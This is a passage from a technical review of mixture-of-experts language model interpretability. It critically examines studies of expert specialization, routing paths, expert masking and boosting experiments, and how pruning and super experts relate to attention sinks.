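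This produced the average of about 11 clusters per expert mentioned earlier. Twenty features assigned at random would occupy 16.6 clusters on average, so an expert's features are more alike than a random selection but still varied. *RouterInterp* compares the average with 1, its prediction for an expert devoted to a single subject. That prediction is too strict, because the paper describes medicine as made up of anatomy, diseases and procedures, which could easily fall into different clusters. Counting the clusters occupied by features from one known subject would give a fairer comparison.

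Across 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, most experts in gpt-oss-20b received each kind of text at or below its rate in the whole collection, though a few received code or scientific papers at much higher rates. One mid-layer expert in the model responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and citations, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as "diode".

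### One expert, one narrow task

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about individual experts. It describes them as specialists in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects or single tokens.

They began with neurons, the numbers computed inside an expert. In 12 models, they trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time. One neuron from a mixture-of-experts model was often enough, while dense models tended to need several. The comparison favours the mixture models somewhat, because each score comes from the best expert in the best layer, and a mixture model has many more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

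To label whole experts, they searched the Pile for the passages where each expert changed the hidden state most. They measured this by the length of the expert's output times its gate weight, $g_i \|E_i(x)\|$, since an expert can run and still output almost nothing. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each expert, based on its top 20 passages and the three words its output most favoured at its peaks. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B.

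Some of the resulting labels describe operations. One OLMoE expert continues chemical word endings such as "-amine", and another closes LaTeX expressions. Other labels are closer to subjects, including patent and legal documents, the administrative geography of Iran, and the rules of role-playing games.

Herbst and colleagues validated the labels in three ways. First, a language model read each label and judged which of 20 passages fitted it. The labelled expert had been active in ten of the passages, and other experts from the same layer had been active in the other ten. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of the expert's ten passages that the model picked with the share of its picks that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and answering "yes" to every passage would score 0.67.

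Second, they used the labels to write new test sentences. For an expert labelled as completing idioms, the sentence might be "We need to address the elephant in the room". The expert should run on the second "the" and raise the score of "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each, and estimated how much each expert's output directly raised the score of the target word. The expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the expert ran. That still supports the label, because the same experts did not run on 80% of sentences written for other experts. How often the expert ranked first is better evidence that it did what the label describes. The estimate also leaves out effects that pass through later layers, and they did not mask the experts.

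Third, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the words that each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the divergence was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks. The result is evidence against experts that each cover a broad subject, but experts that each cover several unrelated topics would produce it too. In the nine-topic example, expert 1's divergence is 0 when measured by subject, because its mix of subjects is the same as the layer's, but 0.318 nats when measured by topic.

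*RouterInterp* tested the labelling method directly by applying it to OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, then asking a language model to predict from each label whether the expert ran in a passage. The expert ran in only 15% of the passages, close to the share of tokens an expert usually receives. The language model had to match the context as well as the word. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26.

| Description of the expert | gpt-oss-20b (F1) | OLMoE (F1) |
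|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Label from the strongest outputs (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Label built from 45 features (*RouterInterp*) | 0.492 | 0.602 |

For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the label from the strongest outputs was so narrow that it scored zero. The feature-based labels did better but are far from complete. In gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the positive predictions the model made from them were wrong. The current version of the work reports that their F1 on gpt-oss-20b is about 65% higher than the token list's, while earlier abstracts gave 57% and 77%.

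Herbst and colleagues looked at the 20 passages with the strongest outputs, while *RouterInterp* examined when an expert runs at all. An expert could run on many unrelated topics but have a large effect on only one of them, so the two methods could describe the same expert differently and both be right. To test whether this is common, researchers could sample an expert's tokens at random from several ranges of output size and score the same label on each range.

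### A sequence of experts

Ye and colleagues accept that single experts handle unrelated things, and look for meaning in the sequence of experts that a token passes through. Their account starts by splitting the hidden state at each layer into a part that the router reads and a perpendicular part that it ignores:

$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W_r\, x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The visible part is the projection of $x$ onto the space spanned by the rows of the router's matrix. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, then $x_{\text{vis}} = V V^\top x$, and the blind part is $x - x_{\text{vis}}$. The selected experts receive both parts. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, the visible part covers at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions.

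Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on each part in six models to predict the top-ranked expert. The visible part predicted the current layer's expert about 99% of the time, as expected, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's expert 65% to 75% of the time. They interpret this to mean that experts turn blind content into the signal for the next router. But the blind part changes little between layers, so a simpler possible explanation is that the next router reads directions that the current one doesn't use.

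The blind part also predicted the current layer's expert about 67% of the time, although it cannot influence that choice. It must therefore contain information correlated with what the router uses.

Classifiers could identify language, token identity and position more easily from the blind part than from the visible part, especially in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that routing in those layers depends little on these surface features. But the blind part has many more dimensions, which gives a classifier an advantage. Comparing the visible part with random subspaces of the same size would remove it. The conclusion also can't extend to the full routing record, because Nuriyev and Kulp could identify most tokens in gpt-oss-20b from their routing alone.

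To study paths, Ye and colleagues recorded the top-ranked expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. They grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, another contained "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents, and a third contained the words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

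Groups like these could arise just because nine choices divide text finely. To compare the parts of the hidden state, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each layer, once by the visible part, once by the blind part and once by the whole. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in each case, so interpretability alone doesn't distinguish the router's signal. But grouping by the visible part brought together different words with related meanings, while the other groupings mostly collected repeats of one word. Ten tokens from a group contained on average 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.4 for the whole hidden state and 1.1 for the blind part.

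*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also found specialized paths in models with ordinary routers. Some handled mostly punctuation, and others handled mostly personal names, time expressions or verbs of speech such as "said". These categories look more like classes of word than meanings shared across languages.

Most full paths occur too rarely for an analyst to test which kinds of token follow them, so a short band of layers is more practical to study. In a 24-layer model with 16 experts per layer, the same study measured an entropy of 22.20 bits for the paths of about 7 million tokens under ordinary routing. That is close to the maximum of about 22.7 bits, which would occur if every token took a different path.

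### What each account predicts

The nine-topic example can show how paths fit with experts that handle unrelated topics. Suppose the next layer divides the same topics differently.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | injuries | vaccines | diets |
| Electronics | antennas | diodes | batteries |
| Law | wills | contracts | patents |

This layer also has an MI of 0 with subject. But a token that goes to expert 1 in both layers can only be about injuries, and each of the other eight pairs of experts also identifies one topic. The pair therefore has an MI of 1.099 nats with subject. So in the same router, single experts can receive unrelated topics while paths have clear meanings.

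For a large collection of medical, technical and legal text, the accounts predict the following.

| Account | Tokens at one expert | MI between subject and expert in one layer | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared group | For group members, much of every subject | Any value, depending on the other experts | The group disappears when the analysis covers all tokens |
| Unrelated topics | A few narrow topics from different subjects | Low | Topics at an expert are as closely related as those within one subject |
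| Narrow task | Tokens that need one operation | Low if the operation occurs in every subject, higher if it belongs to one | A short label fails on randomly chosen tokens |
| Paths | Mixed | Usually low | Paths predict no better than equally fine groups made without the router |

The unrelated-topics and narrow-tasks accounts conflict most sharply, because only the second implies that one short description covers most of the tokens an expert receives. The results from *RouterInterp* favour the unrelated-topics account of which tokens an expert receives, but they don't show whether the expert does one thing or several with those tokens.

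To belong to the shared group, an expert need only rank highly in most domains. It could therefore do one task that every subject needs, such as handling function words, or process a different topic in each subject.

Higher mutual information (MI) is not enough to justify choosing paths over single experts or groups. A path records the expert chosen at each layer, so its true MI with any category is at least as large as that of any expert in it, and adding a layer can never lower it. Longer paths also identify individual words more precisely. A fair comparison would test how well paths predict the category of held-out words against how well equally fine groups made without the router predict it.

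There are also far more groups and paths to choose from than single experts. A layer of OLMoE has 64 experts but 4.4 billion possible sets of eight, and nine layers of gpt-oss-20b allow about 35 trillion top-ranked paths. A search through groups or paths therefore needs the same split between selection and test data as a search through single experts.

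## Intervening on experts to test what they do

Routing data show which tokens reach an expert, a group or a path, but not how the model's output would change without it. To find that out, a researcher has to change the model and measure the effect on its output. The researcher can mask the expert, raise or lower its gate weight, or route tokens to it that it would not normally receive.

### Planning the test

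Suppose that, based on a routing log, expert 12 in layer 9 of a model seems to be used more for mathematics than for other text. The following test could check whether the model needs this expert for mathematics.

1. Write down the expert and the predicted effect in advance, such as "masking this expert will raise the loss on mathematics more than on German".
2. Mask the expert on text that played no part in selecting it.
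3. Measure the loss separately for each category, including categories that should not change.
4. Repeat with control experts from the same layer that are about as busy.
5. Mask an expert that seems to serve another category, and check that the pattern reverses.

The prediction comes first because a layer with 64 experts and ten categories offers 640 combinations, and a few will look selective by chance.

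The controls matter because masking any heavily used expert tends to do damage. If expert 12 runs on 30% of mathematics tokens and a typical expert runs on 12.5%, masking expert 12 disturbs 2.4 times as many mathematics tokens. The loss on mathematics could then rise 2.4 times as much even if every expert were equally useful per token. Good controls therefore match expert 12's usage on mathematics, not just its overall usage, and ideally the size of its output too. If no other expert in the layer is used that often on mathematics, the analyst can make a rougher correction by dividing the rise in loss by the number of tokens disturbed.

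Matched controls also give a p-value, calculated with the permutation-test formula using controls in place of shuffles. Nineteen controls are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. Mixtral has only seven other experts in each layer, so the p-value cannot go below 0.125 without using controls from neighbouring layers.

The last step is to look for a double dissociation, in which masking two experts hurts different tasks. Suppose masking expert A raises the loss by 0.30 on mathematics and 0.02 on German. This result alone could mean that mathematics is more sensitive to damage anywhere in the model. If masking expert B raises the loss by 0.03 on mathematics and 0.25 on German, that sensitivity cannot explain both results, because it predicts that masking B would also hurt mathematics more. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning when they compare patients with different brain injuries.

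### What takes the expert's place

"Masking" can mean several operations that leave the layer in different states. In the four-expert example from the first section, the scores were 0.5, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0, and the layer ran experts 2 and 4. The table shows what remains after each way of masking expert 2.

| Operation | Experts contributing | Gate weights, softmax after top-k | Gate weights, softmax before top-k |
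|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 4 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.61 and 0.22 |
| Set expert 2's output to zero | 4 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Set it to zero and rescale | 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Set its score to minus infinity | 4 and 1 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.57 and 0.35 |

Zeroing expert 2's output changes nothing else in the layer, but the layer then adds less to the hidden state than later layers received during training. Substituting the expert's average output reduces this problem. Rescaling restores the total weight but nearly quadruples expert 4's share. Blocking expert 2's score brings in expert 1, the next-ranked expert, and more than doubles expert 4's weight. Any change in the model's output then reflects the removal of expert 2, the addition of expert 1 and the larger weight on expert 4.

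The choice between zeroing an expert's output and blocking its router score also determines what a result means. The first section described two identical experts, one receiving all the mathematics and the other everything else. Zeroing either expert harms only the text it receives, which produces a perfect double dissociation even though both experts compute the same function. If the analyst blocks either expert's score instead, its tokens go to the other expert and nothing changes.

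Zeroing therefore tests whether the model needs an expert's computation on those tokens, while blocking tests whether it needs that expert rather than the router's next choice. A claim that an expert does something its replacement does not requires evidence that the model still performs worse with the replacement running. Dai and colleagues provided such evidence for DeepSeekMoE's shared expert by running an extra routed expert in its place and finding that the loss still rose sharply.

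### Rerouting and backup

Masking an expert changes the inputs to routers in later layers, so tokens may be sent to different experts there. This rerouting can offset some of the damage from masking or add to it. An analyst can measure its effect by running the masked model twice, once with the later routers working normally and once with each token sent to the same later experts as in the intact model. If the loss rises by 0.30 with normal routing and 0.10 with fixed routing, rerouting accounts for 0.20 of the increase.

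Redundancy can hide an expert's role. Suppose either of two experts can supply a correction that the model needs for mathematics, and the model answers 90% of problems correctly. Masking either one alone might lower accuracy to 89%, while masking both lowers it to 60%. Anyone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but a null result from a single mask shows only that the model can do the task without that expert. A layer of 64 experts has 2,016 pairs, too many to test without some basis for choosing. One natural start is pairing the candidate with the experts the router selects when the candidate is masked.

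### Forcing tokens to an expert

An analyst can also route German text to the supposed mathematics expert and observe its output. That output may have little to do with the expert's role in the model, because training barely constrains an expert on tokens it rarely receives.

Suppose verbs make up 10% of a text and an expert receives 1% of them. If the expert changed so that the loss on each of those verbs rose by one nat, the average loss would rise by only $0.10 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.001$ nats. If the expert receives no verbs, how it would process them has no effect on the loss. Replacing $E(x)$ with $E(x) + h(x)$ leaves the model's output unchanged as long as $h$ is zero on every hidden state that the router sends to the expert. Two models can therefore be equally accurate even if their experts respond very differently to verbs that an experimenter forces through them.

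Poor results on tokens forced through an expert are therefore weak evidence that it has specialized in something else, and good results are weak evidence that it normally helps with such tokens. The same caution applies to an expert that replaces a masked one. The next-ranked expert has probably processed similar hidden states in training, but the fortieth-ranked expert may never have done so.

Forcing the router to select an expert also removes the selected expert with the lowest score, so the measured effect combines adding one expert and removing another. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the selection fixed and changing the gate weight of an already selected expert in small steps, which also keeps the model closer to its normal operation.

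### A model that adds 7

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, tested individual experts in a model small enough to check by hand. The model has one layer with four experts, sends each token to one of them, and adds 7 to three-digit numbers. It writes the answer starting with the ones digit. Each output digit needs one of three operations: add 7 to the ones digit, add 1 where a carry arrives, or copy the digit unchanged.

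In the training run with the clearest specialization, one expert received 88% of the "+7" tokens and another received 87% of the "+1" tokens. That run was unusual. Over five random seeds, the normalized mutual information between expert and operation averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Random assignment would give 0.0008, but a router frozen at its initial weights would be a stricter baseline.

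Smithline and Mascioli then masked the expert that received most of the "+7" tokens in each run. The table shows the average drop in accuracy over the five seeds for the model described so far, whose experts contain a multiplicative gate, and for a version with plain experts.

| Type of expert | Accuracy lost on "+7" | Accuracy lost on "+1" |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 0.38 ± 0.12 | 0.06 ± 0.07 |
| Plain | 0.31 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |

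The damage is clearly selective, but the paper gives no matching five-seed figures for masking the main "+1" expert, so the result is only half of a double dissociation.

Much of the selectivity may also follow from the routing. The model has no layers after the experts, so removing an expert's output can only affect the digits whose tokens went to that expert, unless the model reads its own wrong digits back in. If Smithline and Mascioli masked single experts the way they masked whole components, by setting the output to zero, then masking an expert that received most of the "+7" tokens and few of the "+1" tokens was bound to hurt "+7" more. Four identical experts with the same routing would give the same pattern. Sending the "+7" tokens to one of the other experts would test whether the experts compute different things.

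The label "+7" is also ambiguous. The model adds 7 only at the ones digit, so the "+7 expert" could equally be an expert for the first output digit. The tens digit allows a cleaner test, because the model adds a carried 1 there for 700 of the 1,000 possible inputs and copies the digit for the other 300. An expert that handled "+1" but not copying at that position would be responding to more than position.

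Redundancy also limits how much damage removing an expert can do. When Smithline and Mascioli removed the output of all four plain experts, the model still got 44% of digits right, compared with 12% for a dense model of the same size, because attention was doing part of the arithmetic. Without the experts, accuracy at each digit position was between 38% and 56%, so removing even an expert that handled every "+7" token could lower accuracy by at most about 0.62. The observed drop of 0.31 is 50% to 70% of the drop at a single position when the whole expert layer is removed.

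The model still reached 100% accuracy with its router frozen at random weights, so it doesn't need to divide the work by operation. Smithline and Mascioli treat the experts' specialization as a secondary finding and describe it as a tendency that depends on initialization.

### Ranking experts by routing and by perturbation

The same question is harder to settle in large models. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, picked experts in Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE in two ways and compared what happened when they changed the experts' weights. They call an expert chosen from routing a "domain expert" and give it the score

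$$S_i(D) = \bigl(1 - H_i(D)\bigr)\, A_i(D), \qquad H_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[-\tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i\bigr]$$

Here $A_i(D)$ is the fraction of inputs from domain $D$ on which expert $i$ runs, and $\tilde p_i$ is its gate weight among the selected experts. The score is meant to be high for an expert that the router picks often and with certainty.

In practice the score mostly measures how often the expert runs. With natural logarithms, $-\tilde p \ln \tilde p$ never exceeds 0.368, so the first factor always lies between 0.63 and 1. The formula also keeps only one of the two terms in the entropy of a yes-or-no choice, so a gate weight of 0.02 counts as more certain than a weight of 0.9. The score doesn't compare domains either, so an expert that runs often in every domain gets a high score in all of them. The paper's discussion of its plots confusingly treats low scores as the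 sign of specialization.

A "driver expert" is one whose perturbation changes the model's predictions:

$$\text{CE}(e_i) = \text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_i)$$

$P$ is the model's normal prediction, and $Q_i$ is its prediction after a perturbation of size 1 to the expert's router score. The divergence between them comes closer to a causal test than any routing statistic, but it measures sensitivity to a change in the score, not what the model would lose without the expert. Under Mixtral's rule, raising the score by 1 increases a gate weight of 0.50 to 0.73 but a weight of 0.95 only to 0.98. An expert that dominates its layer can therefore produce a smaller divergence than one in a near tie. Because the divergence has no sign, it also can't show whether the prediction got better or worse.

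Hu and colleagues then multiplied the chosen experts' router scores by a factor below 1, such as 0.8. They measured accuracy on three tasks: recognizing emotions in television dialogue, solving school mathematics problems, and answering MMLU questions. The table gives the results.

| Task | Model | Unchanged | Domain experts reduced | Driver experts reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Mixtral | 0.514 | 0.441 | 0.431 |
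| Emotions | DeepSeekMoE | 0.608 | 0.553 | 0.515 |
| Emotions | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.613 | 0.542 | 0.503 |
| Mathematics | Mixtral | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeekMoE | 0.846 | 0.813 | 0.758 |
| Mathematics | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.812 | 0.804 | 0.750 |
| MMLU | Mixtral | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.625 |
| MMLU | DeepSeekMoE | 0.476 | 0.455 | 0.470 |
| MMLU | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.591 |

The paper concludes that reducing the driver experts does more harm than reducing the domain experts. Its table supports this for emotions and, more clearly, for mathematics. On MMLU, reducing the domain experts did more harm in DeepSeekMoE, and the two kinds were practically tied in Qwen1.5-MoE. For Mixtral on emotions, the table gives 0.431 for the driver experts and 0.441 for the domain experts, a gap of one percentage point. The running text swaps these figures, which would contradict the paper's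 conclusion.

Some of the results for increased weights also look wrong. In all three models, increasing the weights of domain experts gives the same accuracy on mathematics, to four decimal places, as increasing the weights of driver experts. The two sets can't contain the same experts, because reducing their weights gave different results, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

Scaling a router score is a risky way to change an expert's weight because the effect depends on the score's sign. Multiplying a score of 2.0 by 0.8 lowers it to 1.6, but multiplying −1.0 by 0.8 raises it to −0.8. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the routing unchanged, but it can change a score's sign and so reverse the effect of scaling.

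The larger problem is that Hu and colleagues did not include controls in which they reduced random experts or experts matched for usage, so a drop in accuracy might follow from reducing any set used as often. They also report only how reducing each set affects its own task. Showing specialization would require evidence that reducing the mathematics experts harms mathematics more than emotion recognition, and that reducing the emotion recognition experts harms emotion recognition more than mathematics.

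### Masking and boosting language experts

Chen and colleagues did measure the effects across categories. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they masked the experts they had labelled exclusive to one language, five layers at a time. They did this by setting those experts' router scores to $-10^9$, so the router selected the next-ranked experts instead. They tested the model on mathematics problems in eight languages and recorded whether the answer was correct and whether the model wrote it in the right language. They also checked the output language on a translation benchmark.

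The clearest result comes from the last five layers. The table gives the percentage of outputs in the right language for German and Bengali.

| Experts masked | Bengali, mathematics | German, mathematics | Bengali, translation | German, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 86.0 | 99.6 | 95.7 |
| Bengali | 24.8 | 87.2 | 46.4 | 95.9 |
| German | 98.8 | 12.4 | 99.7 | 21.3 |

This double dissociation holds on two benchmarks, even though other experts replaced the masked ones. It is good evidence that these late-layer groups help the model stay in a particular language, but it doesn't show what any single expert does, because each group is spread over five layers. The side effects of masking are less certain because two of the paper's tables conflict. One shows Chinese consistency on the mathematics problems falling from 95.2% to 68.4% when the German experts were masked, which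 is incompatible with the average in the summary table.

In the first five layers, masking mainly affected accuracy. Masking the Bengali experts reduced accuracy in Bengali from 84.8% to 53.6%, and masking the Swahili experts reduced accuracy in Swahili from 54.8% to 6.8%. But masking the Bengali experts also lowered Swahili accuracy by 20 points, and masking the Swahili experts lowered Bengali accuracy by 12. Part of the Swahili drop looks like general fragility, because Swahili lost between 2 and 7 points when Chen and colleagues masked the experts for any one of the other six languages, while Bengali stayed within 2 points of its original accuracy.

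Chen and colleagues conclude that early layers handle understanding and late layers control the output language. The averages fit this well, but no single language clearly shows both parts of this conclusion. Masking late experts also lowered accuracy in Bengali by 8 or 12 points, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. Masking early experts lowered accuracy in German by only 3.2 points, or eight of 250 problems.

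The controls are experts exclusive to other languages, chosen from the same layers by the same rule. But that rule ensures that Bengali text seldom uses the experts exclusive to German. A stricter test would mask shared experts that Bengali uses as often as its exclusive ones. Masking in the middle layers had little effect, but this is weak evidence that those layers are independent of language, because they contain few exclusive experts to mask.

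Bandarkar and colleagues tried the opposite intervention. They identified experts that ran much more often on English mathematics than on general English text, then boosted those experts in the middle layers while the models solved problems in other languages. In the mild version, they added half a standard deviation of the token's router scores to an expert's score. In the strong version, they set the expert's score just above the highest one, which almost guarantees that the expert runs.

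| Model | Experts boosted | Average accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9 | 71.5 |

The averages cover ten languages but exclude English, where performance got slightly worse in all three models. Boosting medical experts on medical exam questions gave smaller average gains of 0.7 to 1.0 points.

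The gains do not come from disturbing the router in general, because suppressing experts never improved performance, and boosting the same kind of expert just outside the middle layers lowered it. Bandarkar and colleagues had to tune the selection threshold and the strength of the boost for each model. If they did so on the test questions, the reported gains are somewhat too high. They do not report whether boosting medical experts helps with mathematics, which is the comparison needed to support a claim about mathematics experts.

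Chen and colleagues got a similar gain by steering the middle layers towards shared experts associated with English. At the best steering strength, the average score over six languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. In both studies, a better score after a boost shows that the experts can help with these problems, but not that the unmodified model relies on them.

### Experts small enough to read

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* tested single experts in a model built to make such tests easy. The model has 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert responds to one direction of the hidden state and adds a multiple of a second direction to it. Comparing that second direction with the model's vocabulary gives a list of the words the expert promotes. One expert's list begins with "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

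*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports that preventing the router from selecting one expert labelled for time reduced the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking one labelled for geography reduced the probability of place words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this control matched only the number of experts blocked, not how often they were used. A layer runs only a handful of its experts for each token, so a randomly chosen expert almost never runs, and blocking it changes nothing regardless of what it does. Blocking the experts labelled for numbers and for words like "moreover" also had almost no effect, which the paper attributes to the router rarely selecting them on the test prompts.

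The study has a useful check for backup. Blocking 99 of the time expert's neighbours along with it left the drop almost unchanged, at 33.4%. If the neighbours had been covering for the expert, blocking them too should have made the drop larger. (They may also simply not have been running.)

Two other interventions change an expert's output but leave it selected, so no other expert takes its place. Replacing the geography expert's output direction lowered the probability of place words by 45.8%, with no change on unrelated prompts. This is about twice the effect of blocking the router from selecting that expert, perhaps because the expert selected instead also produced some place words. The new output direction could also have favoured other words, so comparing the two figures does not give the replacement expert's exact contribution. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious",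 zeroing the most heavily weighted expert in one layer cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Because that expert was chosen for its weight on that prompt, a large effect is less surprising than it would be for an expert chosen in advance.

Steering had the largest effects but is the least able to isolate a single expert. It moves a token's position in the router's space towards a chosen expert. At full strength, this raised the total probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49. But the move changes the scores of every expert in the layer, so it tests a neighbourhood of experts more than the chosen one. When the researchers steered towards a time expert and a geography expert in the same layer, the increase for time words fell from 567% to 41%. When they instead paired the time expert with a number expert in a different layer, the increase was still 513%.

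These experts are much easier to label than conventional ones, which can write in many directions at once and so can't be described by a single list of words. Even so, only about 15% of these experts had a word list with one clear theme.

Researchers can still compare the outputs of conventional experts directly. Hu and colleagues cite a finding from *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) that the output of the top-weighted expert often closely matches the combined output of all the selected experts. This could mean the top expert has nearly all the weight, or the selected experts produce nearly the same vector. Zeroing the top expert and rescaling the other experts' weights would distinguish these explanations, because the layer's output would change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

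## Where routing frequency and importance come apart

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few experts per token but has to keep all of them in memory. Researchers therefore look for experts they can delete, a process called pruning. The simplest rule is to delete the experts the router selects least often. Pruning by this rule also tests whether routing frequency predicts how much the model's performance depends on an expert.

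### Three experts out of 6,144

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, 6,144 in all. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the largest value in each expert's output over a collection of web text. The top three experts reached 744, 540 and 430, while the fourth reached 63.5. The paper defines a "super expert" as one whose largest value is in the model's top 0.5%, exceeds a tenth of the model's maximum, and occurs in a layer where very large values build up in the hidden states.

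They then made several models skip their super experts whenever the router selected them, and compared the results with those from skipping the same number of randomly chosen experts. The table gives average scores over nine standard tasks in the first three rows and five harder tasks in the last two.

| Model | Experts skipped | Intact model | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
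| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3's accuracy with reasoning mode off fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Skipping random experts left it at 89.8%, and choosing the random experts from the same layers made no real difference.

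The damage also looks selective, because Qwen3 lost only 3.5 points on a set of easy science questions. The way the three experts work suggests an explanation other than specialization in mathematics, which is what a researcher might conclude from these two tasks alone.

### Extreme outputs and attention sinks

Attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens. It consists of many parallel units, called heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens available to it, even when it has nothing useful to add. In many language models, most of the weight then goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink.

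Su and colleagues trace the sink back to the super experts:

1. The router gives the first token an exceptionally high score for the super expert.
2. The expert adds an enormous value to that token's hidden state. In Qwen3, one expert each in layers 1, 2 and 3 does this in turn.
3. Later layers rescale every hidden state before attention. The enormous value dominates the rescaling, so the information that a head can copy from the first token becomes very small.
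4. Other tokens still match the first token strongly, so heads can put their spare weight on it and add almost nothing to the output.

When Su and colleagues skipped the three experts in Qwen3, the attention going to the first token fell by about 90% across layers, and the model repeated phrases until it reached the length limit. This repetition would explain why scores fell more on GSM8K, which requires a written solution, than on the science questions, which only require choosing among listed answers. The DeepSeek-R1 results fit the same explanation. Its perplexity on encyclopedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its scores on tasks that need long reasoning fell almost to zero.

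Su and colleagues also traced the extreme outputs in Qwen3 to one weight in each of the three experts. All three feed the same coordinate of the hidden state, number 940 of 2,048. Removing only these weights made the model repeat itself.

The experiments do not show whether the loss of the sink accounts for all the damage. Restoring the missing values in the first token's hidden state while still skipping the experts would test this. The random controls are also weak, because a random expert seldom runs on the first token. Seven other experts in each of these Qwen3 layers run on it, so skipping those would be a closer comparison. In DeepSeek-R1, five of the ten super experts are shared experts, so the fall to 1.8 is not due to routed experts alone.

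### What a routing log would show

Su and colleagues found the same super experts in English, Chinese, mathematics, code, legal text and medical text. The experts also stayed the same after further training of the base models. This stability makes sense if they act mainly on the first token, because its hidden state can't pick up a topic from earlier text.

A category statistic would miss an expert that receives the first token of every text and otherwise an equal share of each category, because that expert adds nothing to the mutual information between expert and category. If one category had shorter texts, first tokens would make up more of it, and the expert would appear to specialize in that category, but only because of text length. A study that logs one marked word in the middle of each sentence would not record the first token.

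The paper plots router scores for first tokens and other tokens but does not say how often the router selects each super expert. Selection frequency would not show that a super expert is important at either of two extremes. If the expert ran only on the first token of each 2,000-token text, it would process 0.05% of tokens, compared with 6.25% under even usage, and a rule that removes the least-used experts would delete it first. If it also received an ordinary share of the other tokens, its frequency would be about average. The second case is more likely, since the router's scores for other tokens were fairly even across experts.

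### Rarely used experts

If the router's favourites did nearly all the work, deleting the rest would cost little. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* reports tests of this on GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Keeping the most activated 75% of experts still lowered performance by more than 10%. (The paper also uses the name "super experts", but for the experts that run most often. Su and colleagues define them by the size of their outputs.)

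The paper concludes that rarely activated experts hold scattered but indispensable knowledge. The result shows that low usage doesn't imply uselessness, but not that any one of the deleted experts was important. Even rarely used experts affect most tokens when taken together. Suppose the least-used quarter handles only 2% of the routing in a model with 26 mixture-of-experts layers and six experts per token in each layer. Each token then goes through 156 expert runs. If the choices were independent, about 4% of tokens ($0.98^{156}$) would never use a deleted expert, and the other 96% would lose at least one. Deleting a random quarter of the experts would show how much of the 10% comes simply from losing that many experts.

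### Why usage and contribution differ

The four-expert example from the first section shows what a frequency count leaves out. If an engineer deletes expert 2, which had a gate weight of 0.73, expert 1 replaces it with a weight of 0.38 and expert 4's weight rises by 0.35. The layer's output changes by

$$y - y' = \bigl[\,0.73\,E_2(x) - 0.38\,E_1(x)\,\bigr] - 0.35\,E_4(x)$$

The coefficients add up to zero, so if the three experts produce the same vector, deleting expert 2 changes nothing. If expert 2's output is long and points in a different direction from the others, the change is large. The log contains the same entry for expert 2 in both cases.

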